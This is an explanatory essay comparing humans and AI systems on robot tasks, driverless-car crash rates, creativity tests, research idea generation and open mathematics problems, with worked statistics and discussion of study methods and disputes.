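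The models' other failures on that task were clearer. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off to its charger within six seconds. A person would know that someone has to walk over and pick the butter up. No model detected in any attempt that the recipient had left the desk. Waiting for the pickup and detecting the recipient's absence don't require much skill with maps or steering, and the necessary commands were available.

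Even this simple robot didn't remove the confound completely. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, turned the robot to get a better view, overshot, became disoriented and never gave an answer. In another incident, a model tried to warn people about stairs and drove off the edge while moving closer to photograph them. It had misjudged how the robot moved, but going near the stairs was also a poor decision.

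The people were slower than the models on every task, probably because the interface was designed for models. An employer might accept some delay if the butter is more likely to be delivered. The models tested date from 2025, and Astra's later results suggest that newer ones may be better at directing robots, though those results come from a simulation. Specialized training didn't help at the time. Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini made for robots, averaged 27%.

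### Crashes per million miles

Driving offers the most developed comparison between people and machines in the physical world, because both use the same roads, and police and insurers already record crashes. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its researchers compare the cars' crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers.

The human benchmark has to match the places where the driverless cars drive. A company report, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), explains that benchmarks must be tailored to the conditions a driving system is designed for and to crash severity. City streets have more junctions than suburban roads, and motorways have no ordinary junctions. A fair benchmark therefore weights each place and road type by its share of the driverless cars' mileage.

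An example with invented figures shows the steps. Suppose police record 2.25 injury crashes per million miles of human driving in the city and 1 in the suburbs, and a driverless fleet does 80% of its driving in the city. The matched human rate is

0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 2 per million miles

People don't report every crash to the police, whereas federal rules require driverless companies to report theirs. If police never hear about a third of the injury crashes, the actual human rate is

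2 / (1 − 1/3) = 3 per million miles

Suppose the fleet has 4 injury crashes in 7.1 million miles, a rate of 0.56 per million miles. The reduction is 1 − 0.56/3, or 81%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be 72%. The correction favours the company, so critics are right to check it, but in this example the reduction is large even without it.

Four crashes is so few that chance alone could have made it two or seven. A 95% confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average runs from about 1.1 to 10.2 crashes over that distance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 52% to 95%. If the fleet then drove 56.7 million miles and had 34 injury crashes, the reduction would be about the same, at 80%, but the interval would narrow to between 72% and 86%. More driving wouldn't correct errors in the human benchmark, though, such as a wrong guess about how many crashes go unreported.

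Real studies have covered similar distances. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues in 2024 compared Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the study adjusted for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting.

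A 2025 follow-up published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since reported driving 170.7 million miles up to December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a study that compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in four cities with those of human drivers. Property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower. The researchers also compared Waymo only with people driving the latest generation of vehicles, because automatic braking and similar aids in newer cars might explain some of the difference. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

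Federal crash reports cover every driverless company in the United States, but they don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The pattern agrees with Kusano and colleagues' finding on intersections. The mix can't show whether the total has fallen, because a fleet could have the same mix with twice as many crashes.

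The evidence on deaths is much weaker than the evidence on injuries, because deaths are too rare for the same method to give a clear answer yet. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that it takes many more miles to show a statistically clear difference in rarer, more severe crashes. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so an average driver would expect about 2.4 over Waymo's 200 million. A fleet that was only as safe as average would still have a 9% chance of no deaths over that distance.

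### What a low crash rate leaves open

Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has chosen. Comparing them with human drivers on the same streets addresses the complaint that these areas are easier, but a good crash rate in Phoenix is weak evidence of how the cars would do in snow or on mountain roads. Human drivers still handle a wider range of settings. A person who passes a driving test in Phoenix may legally drive to Alaska and would probably complete the trip.

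The comparison also depends on which drivers are included. An average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. In its 2020 report on its methods, Waymo accepts that comparing its system only with people at their worst would be too easy a test, and sets out to find a benchmark that reflects a normally safe driver. The average for all drivers is still relevant to deciding whether a city should allow driverless taxis, because the taxis would replace trips by all sorts of drivers. But it is the wrong benchmark for the claim that the cars drive better than a careful person.

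When a Waymo car encounters an unclear situation, it can request advice from staff at a remote centre. Waymo says that the car still does the driving. If so, remote staff can hardly help avoid crashes that require braking within a second, because there is no time to consult them. But they may help a good deal in getting a car past confusing roadworks. The crash rate therefore mostly reflects the car's own ability, while completed journeys reflect the combined work of the car and the staff. To separate their contributions, a researcher would need to know how often the cars request help and what happens when nobody answers.

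Critics also object that Waymo's own employees wrote many of the studies. A company chooses which comparisons to publish, and small decisions about the benchmark can change the result, as in the example above. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared two driverless companies with human-driven Uber cars in San Francisco, using mileage and crash reports mostly from state and federal regulators. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than the human drivers, and its rival Cruise had significantly more. This is somewhat reassuring, since the same measure could evidently produce a bad result for a driverless company. However, Waymo had driven only about a million miles under the permit in question, and the comparison was simpler than the later ones.

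The most general objection is that avoiding crashes is a small part of physical competence. A car controls its speed and direction and tries to avoid contact, while a household robot has to handle objects in almost every task. The OECD, which rates AI on several separate abilities, gives handling objects its own scale. Driving depends heavily on seeing and moving, the skills Moravec thought hardest for machines, but it doesn't involve handling objects, which could explain why it seems to be an exception to his paradox.

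Passengers and insurers can learn what they need from a crash rate, even a narrow one. Household tests could use a similar measure. BEHAVIOR scores a robot on the goal conditions it has met by the end of a task, so breaking a vase along the way doesn't affect the score unless the vase was part of the goal. He and colleagues mention separate work that measures how safely robots handle objects and what happens to the things nearby. An employer sending a robot into people's homes would want to compare its breakages per thousand chores with those of human cleaners.

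## Creativity tests taken by people and language models

Checking whether an idea is creative is not as simple as checking whether a car has crashed. Psychologists usually define a creative idea as both novel and appropriate (useful, valuable or at least suited to the task). *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why both criteria matter. People saw a noun and answered with a verb. Random verbs were the most novel and least appropriate, common verbs were the least novel and most appropriate, and creative answers fell in between.

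The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone first called time a river. Exploring finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a new sonnet or chess opening. Transforming changes the rules to allow ideas that were impossible before, as mathematicians did when they dropped one of Euclid's axioms and found that consistent geometries remained. The tests that researchers give to both people and language models mostly measure combining, and a test lasting a few minutes gives hardly any opportunity for transforming.

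### How the two main tests work

Google DeepMind leaves creativity out of its profile of AI abilities, but psychologists have tested it for decades. They usually measure divergent thinking, which means producing many varied answers to an open question. In the most common test of this kind, the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, and researchers score the number, variety and originality of those uses.

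Suppose someone suggests turning a sheet of paper into a hat, folding it into an origami bird and writing a note on it. They score three for number but two for variety, because, as *The impact of binaural beats on creativity* explains, a hat and origami both count as folding. For originality, *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* had three raters mark each answer from 1 to 5 and averaged their marks. If the averages for the three uses are 3, 2 and 1, the originality score is 2. Other researchers count an answer as original if few other participants gave it.

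How rare an answer is depends on who else took the test and when. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, point out that using a paper clip to change the card in a phone had gone from a rare answer to one of the most common in a decade. They designed the Divergent Association Task to be quicker and to need no judges. People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones.

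The program uses GloVe, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector. GloVe learned from billions of web pages to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The distance between two words with vectors *u* and *v* is

d = 100 × (1 − cos θ), where cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

and θ is the angle between the vectors. Real vectors are long, but two numbers are enough to show the method. If "cat" is (4, 3), "dog" is (3, 4) and "thimble" is (3, −4), each vector has length 5. For cat and dog, cos θ is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the distance is 4. For cat and thimble it is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the distance is 100.

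The score is the average distance between all pairs of words. One participant's list included "bag", "office" and "shoes". Bag and shoes are 50 apart, bag and office 81, and office and shoes 79, so the average for these three words is 70. Replacing "shoes" with "tree" changes the distances to 81, 73 and 78 and raises the average to about 77. The full list of seven words has 21 pairs, with an average distance of 78, about what a typical person scores. Most scores fall between 65 and 90.

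### The average person and the top tenth

Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave the Alternative Uses Task to 256 English speakers aged 19 to 40 and to three chatbots, including one based on GPT-4. The task was to think of creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. People had 30 seconds for each object. Each chatbot took the test 11 times. The instructions limited the chatbots to a set number of ideas, each one to three words long, because they otherwise wrote more and longer answers than people did. Six raters, who did not know that any answers came from AI, scored the answers for creativity from 1 to 5.

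The chatbots averaged 2.91 and the people 2.47, a difference of nearly one standard deviation in the human scores. The chatbots scored higher partly because some people gave only ordinary or confused uses, which the chatbots rarely did.

The claim in the study's title depends on how the ideas are scored. When the scores for each participant's best ideas were averaged over the four objects, the top person narrowly beat the top chatbot session, 1.06 to 1.04, on a computer's measure of the distance in meaning between object and use. The top chatbot session won on the raters' marks, 4.63 to 4.25. The people also had more chances of an exceptional result, since there were 256 of them and only 33 chatbot sessions.

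Scores also depend on the number of ideas. Koivisto and Grassini (2024), in *Author Correction*, fixed an error in their analysis and found that each extra idea raised the mark for a participant's best idea by about 0.14 points. In the original analysis, each extra idea lowered the average mark by about 0.09. A chatbot can write a hundred ideas while a person types three, so a comparison of best ideas depends heavily on how many each side may submit. Somebody would also have to pick the best of the hundred. The 30-second limit probably held people back as well, and a later replication found that *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*.

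GPT-4 also scored higher than most people in other early studies. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, compared it with 151 people on three tests and found its answers more original on all three, after adjusting for the number of answers. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task.

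GPT-4 ranked lower in the largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), which used the word-list scores of 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries, balanced by age and sex. The volunteers had found the test's website themselves, so they may have been more interested in creativity than most people. Each model answered 500 times. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's GeminiPro scored about the same as the human average. At its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, better than 72% of people. Chen and Ding's 96% came from a different group of people and from the answer GPT-4 gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

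Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested a wider range of models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people, and the top tenth scored even higher.

That comparison is slightly biased against the models, because it selects people for having done well on the same test, and some of the top half were lucky. When Olson and colleagues gave 50 people the test twice, two weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and would average about 0.58 (0.8 × 0.73) on a second attempt. This is roughly the 72nd percentile, level with GPT-4 at its most random setting. The top tenth would fall from about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean to 1.28, which is still around the 90th percentile. The models' deficit against the top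 half may therefore be mostly an effect of selection, but their deficit against the top tenth looks real.

More recent models don't seem to have closed the gap. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 26,585 people, who averaged 80.86. Its regression results imply an average of about 83.5 for the Chinese model Kimi 2.6, above the human average, but only about 78.8 for two Claude models and 76.8 for five OpenAI models, some of them old. The comparison is rough because the models' scores use all ten words instead of the usual seven, and it leaves out the strongest models now available.

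Scores rose with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but the gains shrank as models grew. The fitted curve peaks at about 96 billion parameters and then declines. The exact peak means little, because a curve of that type has to change direction somewhere and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates. Still, the largest models did not outperform smaller ones as they have on tests of planning and problem-solving.

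*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the findings on people and AI contradictory and attributes this to differences in method. A review by Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, finds that models beat average people in most independent comparisons, by between 0.5 and 2.6 standard deviations. It also notes, as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues do, that the highest-scoring people remain ahead in large samples.

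### Whether the scores measure creativity

These scores matter only if they reflect something beyond the test, and for people there is some evidence that they do. In one of Olson and colleagues' samples, word-list scores correlated at 0.32 with originality on the Alternative Uses Task, so either score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.50 among participants who had followed the instructions most closely, and 0.13 in a later study with a shortened task. These correlations are modest, but the older creativity tests correlate no more strongly with one another.

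Agreement between tests doesn't show that they predict creative work. Zhuo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis to support the claim that divergent thinking predicts creative achievement, but Huang and colleagues list the gap between laboratory tasks and real achievement as one of the field's persistent problems. In Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), Olson says his own test measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

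Even a strong link between word test scores and creativity in people might not hold for models, just as a bar exam score can mean different things for a lawyer and a machine. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tried to check this with haikus, film synopses and very short stories. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 both on the word test and on a computer measure of how widely each text ranged in meaning. But both scores increase with the distance between words. Human haikus and synopses scored higher on the computer measure than those of either model, though the people who wrote them were probably practised writers, unlike the people who took the word test. The study also cites earlier work with human judges, in which AI stories passed a test of creative writing 3 to 10 times less often than professional writers' stories.

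A model's training data may also have included the test. Lists of unusual uses for a brick are easy to find online, so an idea that raters judge original could be a copy. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to the word test can't be ruled out, because most commercial developers don't disclose their training data. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) used two versions of the word test, which differed only in whether the prompt named it. Nakajima and colleagues named the test and asked models to maximise their score on it. Most model families scored higher with this prompt than with the ordinary instructions, so these models had evidently learned something about how the test works.

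The most damaging result for the word test came from a program that picked nouns at random. Nakajima and colleagues had it draw ten nouns from a dictionary database 500 times, and no model family beat its average score at any setting. They had replaced GloVe with a newer distance measure that rare words distort less, but Chen and Ding had also found that random words generally scored highest. A program that chose words by looking up the distances could presumably score even higher without producing a list anyone would call creative.

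The test can still be informative about people, because people find it hard to choose words at random. Someone who has just written "cat" tends to think of "dog", and has to resist the association to score well. A program that draws words at random from a dictionary has no such associations. Language models fall somewhere between the two. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model scored higher when asked for very different words than when asked for any ten words. The models were therefore responding to the instructions, though this does not by itself make them creative.

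Nakajima and colleagues propose a version of the test that restores the second half of the definition. Test-takers get a cue word and must give answers that differ from one another but still relate to the cue. For "unity", one model's list included "harmony", "fragmentation" and "coalition". Random words no longer score well because they are unrelated to the cue. Smaller models tended to give more varied answers, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue. The human comparison used only 99 lists from 11 people.

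The remedy might still reward a program that chose words only slightly related to the cue. A model passes the relevance test if its words are, on average, clearly closer to the cue than random words, and after that only variety counts. The Alternative Uses Task is harder to game this way because human raters can reject nonsense. But Koivisto and Grassini told their raters to put novelty before usefulness, and nobody had to make any of the ideas work. Researchers who test scientific ideas can go further and run the experiments.

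### One answer and a thousand answers

In all these comparisons, each list or session is scored separately, so a model can score well and still give nearly everybody the same answer. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". For GPT-4-turbo, a later version, more than 90% of lists contained "ocean". The most common word among the 100,000 people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of lists.

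This matters especially for tests that define originality as rarity. If only one person in 200 suggests a particular use for a rope, that use counts as original when a model gives it, even if the model gives it in most of its sessions. Koivisto and Grassini noticed such repetition in their pilot runs, so they stopped at 11 sessions for each chatbot.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured the quality of individual stories and the variety of the whole set. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing about the AI ideas.

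| Compared with writers working alone | One AI idea available | Up to five AI ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the group, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increases in similarity are small in points, but they are about a tenth of the range among stories by people working alone. Those stories differed on this measure by only 8.1 points from the least typical to the most typical. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer gains from using the AI while readers as a whole get less variety.

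All the writers had also taken the word test. The AI's ideas hardly helped high scorers, whose stories were rated well either way. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, enough for them to catch up with the high scorers. This is also some evidence that the word test predicts how well people do one kind of creative work, writing very short stories.

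Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that AI models working alone repeat themselves and also resemble other companies' models, which could narrow human creativity over time. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and disputed the description. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and only 13.6% to a weaver, while the rest of the comparisons ranged from a pickpocket to a glacier. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) To measure the variety, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of comparisons,

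N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of comparison *i*. Three equally common comparisons would give N = 3. The result was 6.23 for all answers, but 1.86 for those that offered just one metaphor. On this example, the correction makes the models look more repetitive, since one dominant metaphor is less varied than two. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. They add that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it makes a poor representative of the rest.

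Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the similarity measure is stronger. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as alike if their similarity was above a threshold such as 0.8, where 1 means identical. For comparison, they used answers to unrelated prompts, which typically scored about 0.11. But any two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

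Neither study asked people for their own metaphors. People have long compared time to a river, so a crowd of 750 might also choose that comparison often. The word test does have a human baseline, and the difference there is large, at 70% for "microscope" against 1.4% for "car". *Human vs. LLM Creativity* likewise describes models' collective output as highly homogeneous compared with human writing. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares the spread of answers from people and models on both main tests, which is the kind of comparison needed to settle the dispute over metaphors.

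It is also debatable whether a model should be compared with one person or with a crowd. A person who took the word test 500 times, forgetting each attempt, might well repeat the same favourite words, and would be the fair comparison for judging how inventive a model is. A crowd is the fair comparison for judging the effect on a culture whose writers all consult the same few models, because each model's answers replace those of many people.

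After a method of choosing words meant to add variety largely failed, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one method is little evidence about others, and that prompting reliably made the answers more varied. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting also made it repeat its most common words less. So at least part of the sameness comes from how models answer by default, not from limits on what they can produce.

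More varied answers aren't necessarily more creative, since random words are the most varied. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the gain from prompting as distance between answers, which doesn't show whether the extra answers were any good. Prompting for variety also only helps if users think to do it. If most people type a short request and take the first answer, most of them will still get the same metaphor, that time is a river.

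## Research ideas judged first on paper and then by results

Raters judged the unusual uses for a rope without seeing anyone try them. Researchers can test a scientific idea more thoroughly by carrying it out, as a group at Stanford University did with ideas from people and from AI. Experts first rated the ideas on paper, and the group then paid other experts to turn some of them into finished studies.

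### A hundred researchers and their ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas. The 24 who did both never reviewed their own. Writers had ten days and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas. They spent an average of five and a half hours on their ideas.

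All the ideas were about prompting, meaning better ways to word or sequence requests to a language model. They covered seven topics, such as reducing models' bias and improving their mathematics. A researcher can test an idea like this in a few months without much hardware.

The AI ideas came from a system built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas and threw out near-duplicates, leaving only about 200. It then compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds and kept those that won most often. For a third group of ideas, Si picked the best AI proposals by hand.

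Si and colleagues tried to remove anything that might reveal whether a person or an AI had written an idea. For each topic a person chose, the AI also wrote an idea, following the same instructions and template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones.

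Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five scales. These are the averages from 298 reviews, some of which count towards both AI columns because the two AI groups shared 17 ideas.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
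| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Several reviews of one idea are not independent evidence, and some reviewers are more generous than others. Si and colleagues therefore ran the comparison three ways, using single reviews, the average for each idea, and the difference between each reviewer's own scores for AI and human ideas. The AI ideas led on novelty every time, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. With one average per idea, the lead was 5.62 − 4.86 = 0.76 points. Its standard error, from the spread of scores among the 49 ideas in each group, was

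√(1.26²/49 + 1.39²/49) = 0.27

The lead was therefore 2.8 times its standard error, and a lead that large would rarely occur by chance. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were too small to rule out chance.

The human baseline consisted of experts' ordinary ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The AI system could choose from thousands of attempts. This comparison is reasonable for someone who needs a project soon, but it doesn't show how the AI ideas would have compared with the researchers' best.

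Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and compared which ideas each half put in the top and bottom quarters, the two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar check on finished papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found 66% agreement. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility scores (0.10).

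### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

In the second experiment, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers chose their topics but were randomly assigned an idea, and were not told whether it came from a human or AI. They had three months and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and handed in the code and a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

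| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every scale when judged on paper, but lower when judged by results. It is less certain that the human ideas turned out better. When each review is counted separately, their final lead is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but not for novelty. None of the final differences is significant under the safer method of counting each idea once.

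The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is stronger. Si and colleagues subtracted each idea's score on paper from its score after execution and compared the average changes. On effectiveness, AI ideas lost 1.88 points and human ideas lost 0.05, a difference of 1.83 that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003). This difference combines the AI ideas' 1.17-point lead on paper with their 0.66-point deficit after execution, so it is strong evidence that the lead disappeared but much weaker evidence that the human ideas ended up ahead.

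Luck may also explain some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas in the second experiment had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for the AI system's full set of 49. The 19 human ideas had scored slightly below the average for their full set. If both falls are measured from the full sets' averages, the AI ideas fell about 1.04 points more than the human ideas, rather than 1.83, which is still a large difference.

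The lower novelty scores are surprising, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. The second group of reviewers spent 52 minutes on each review, compared with 32 for the first group, and had a full paper and its code to read. They may have recognised familiar methods that the first group missed. If so, the early novelty scores partly measured how new a proposal sounded.

Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the result. Researchers made about three changes to each idea, mostly to datasets, sample sizes and ways of scoring. Six of the AI proposals called for people to judge the output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of the six for planning to consult native speakers, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Leaving out these six ideas did not change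 the conclusions. People carrying out human ideas worked about 19 hours longer on average, but reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code and for faithfulness to the original idea.

On most scales, an idea's score on paper was only weakly related to its score after the project was finished. Novelty on paper and the worth of the finished work are therefore different dimensions, and in these experiments AI had a clear lead only in novelty. The experiments covered one kind of research, only 43 finished projects and a model from 2024. They can't show whether newer models have the same weakness or whether it extends to chemistry.

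As with the creativity tests, scoring ideas one at a time does not show how repetitive a model is. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) instead compares the distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in human-written papers.

### Agents that run the whole study

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left everything to AI agents, unlike the Stanford experiments, in which people did all the laboratory work. The researchers took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments.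 One of each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both said no, and the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, one point higher than for quality in each case, so here too the ideas seemed better than the work done on them. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with. The agents did the engineering with almost no help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines.

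The agents went wrong when interpreting their experiments. The agent studying personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours trying three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. The other agent tested a few signals inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers gave the agents many of the criticisms that the authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. Kirgis and his co-authors disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of a bad approach.

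Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a similar way, which makes it less likely that a fault in one model or its harness caused the failures. The comparison with people is imprecise because the authors had worked on their questions for months, and no researcher attempted them in six days. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the results.

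Blind review would remove the graders' bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted. Kirgis and colleagues therefore see the two methods as complementary.

Measures of progress that rely on tasks software can grade can miss weak judgement. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work, according to AP.

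### Who found the enzyme

It can also be hard to tell whose idea a successful result was. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent found short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of these genes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic said its scientists had only given the first instructions and done the laboratory experiments.

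Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had used Claude for much of that work and had shown it drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper on the enzymes. He doubted the agents could have found something so rare so quickly. Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

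NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Anthropic accepts that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his group knew about the repeats more than a year earlier.

Both accounts could be true, since a discovery can be new to the published record but already known to specialists. If the agents found the pattern unaided, they showed real skill at searching DNA, and Mestre's earlier work affects only who gets credit. If his drafts reached the model, the result is weak evidence of discovery. His conversations with Claude weren't the only possible route, because he is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes, and patent applications normally become public. An outsider would need the training data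 and the agents' full records to determine what happened. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, though its scientists had given the agents five example enzymes.

The value of the finding is also uncertain. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and some outside experts called the result early and incremental, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Like the Stanford proposals, the finding was first judged before anyone had done the work that would show how much it matters.

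### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematicians have had similar arguments about AI results. In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao complained that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the human help, and how much of the answer already existed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to meet these objections by choosing the problems beforehand.

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of mathematical questions, some forgotten and some central to their fields. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them. From the 652 still open in August 2026, Bloom selected 68 that seemed especially interesting and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help.

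GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more.

The cost per solution is much higher when failed attempts are counted. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five solutions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that finding solutions to ten other open problems took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. That is about $200 each, but the figure seems to cover only problems that the model solved.

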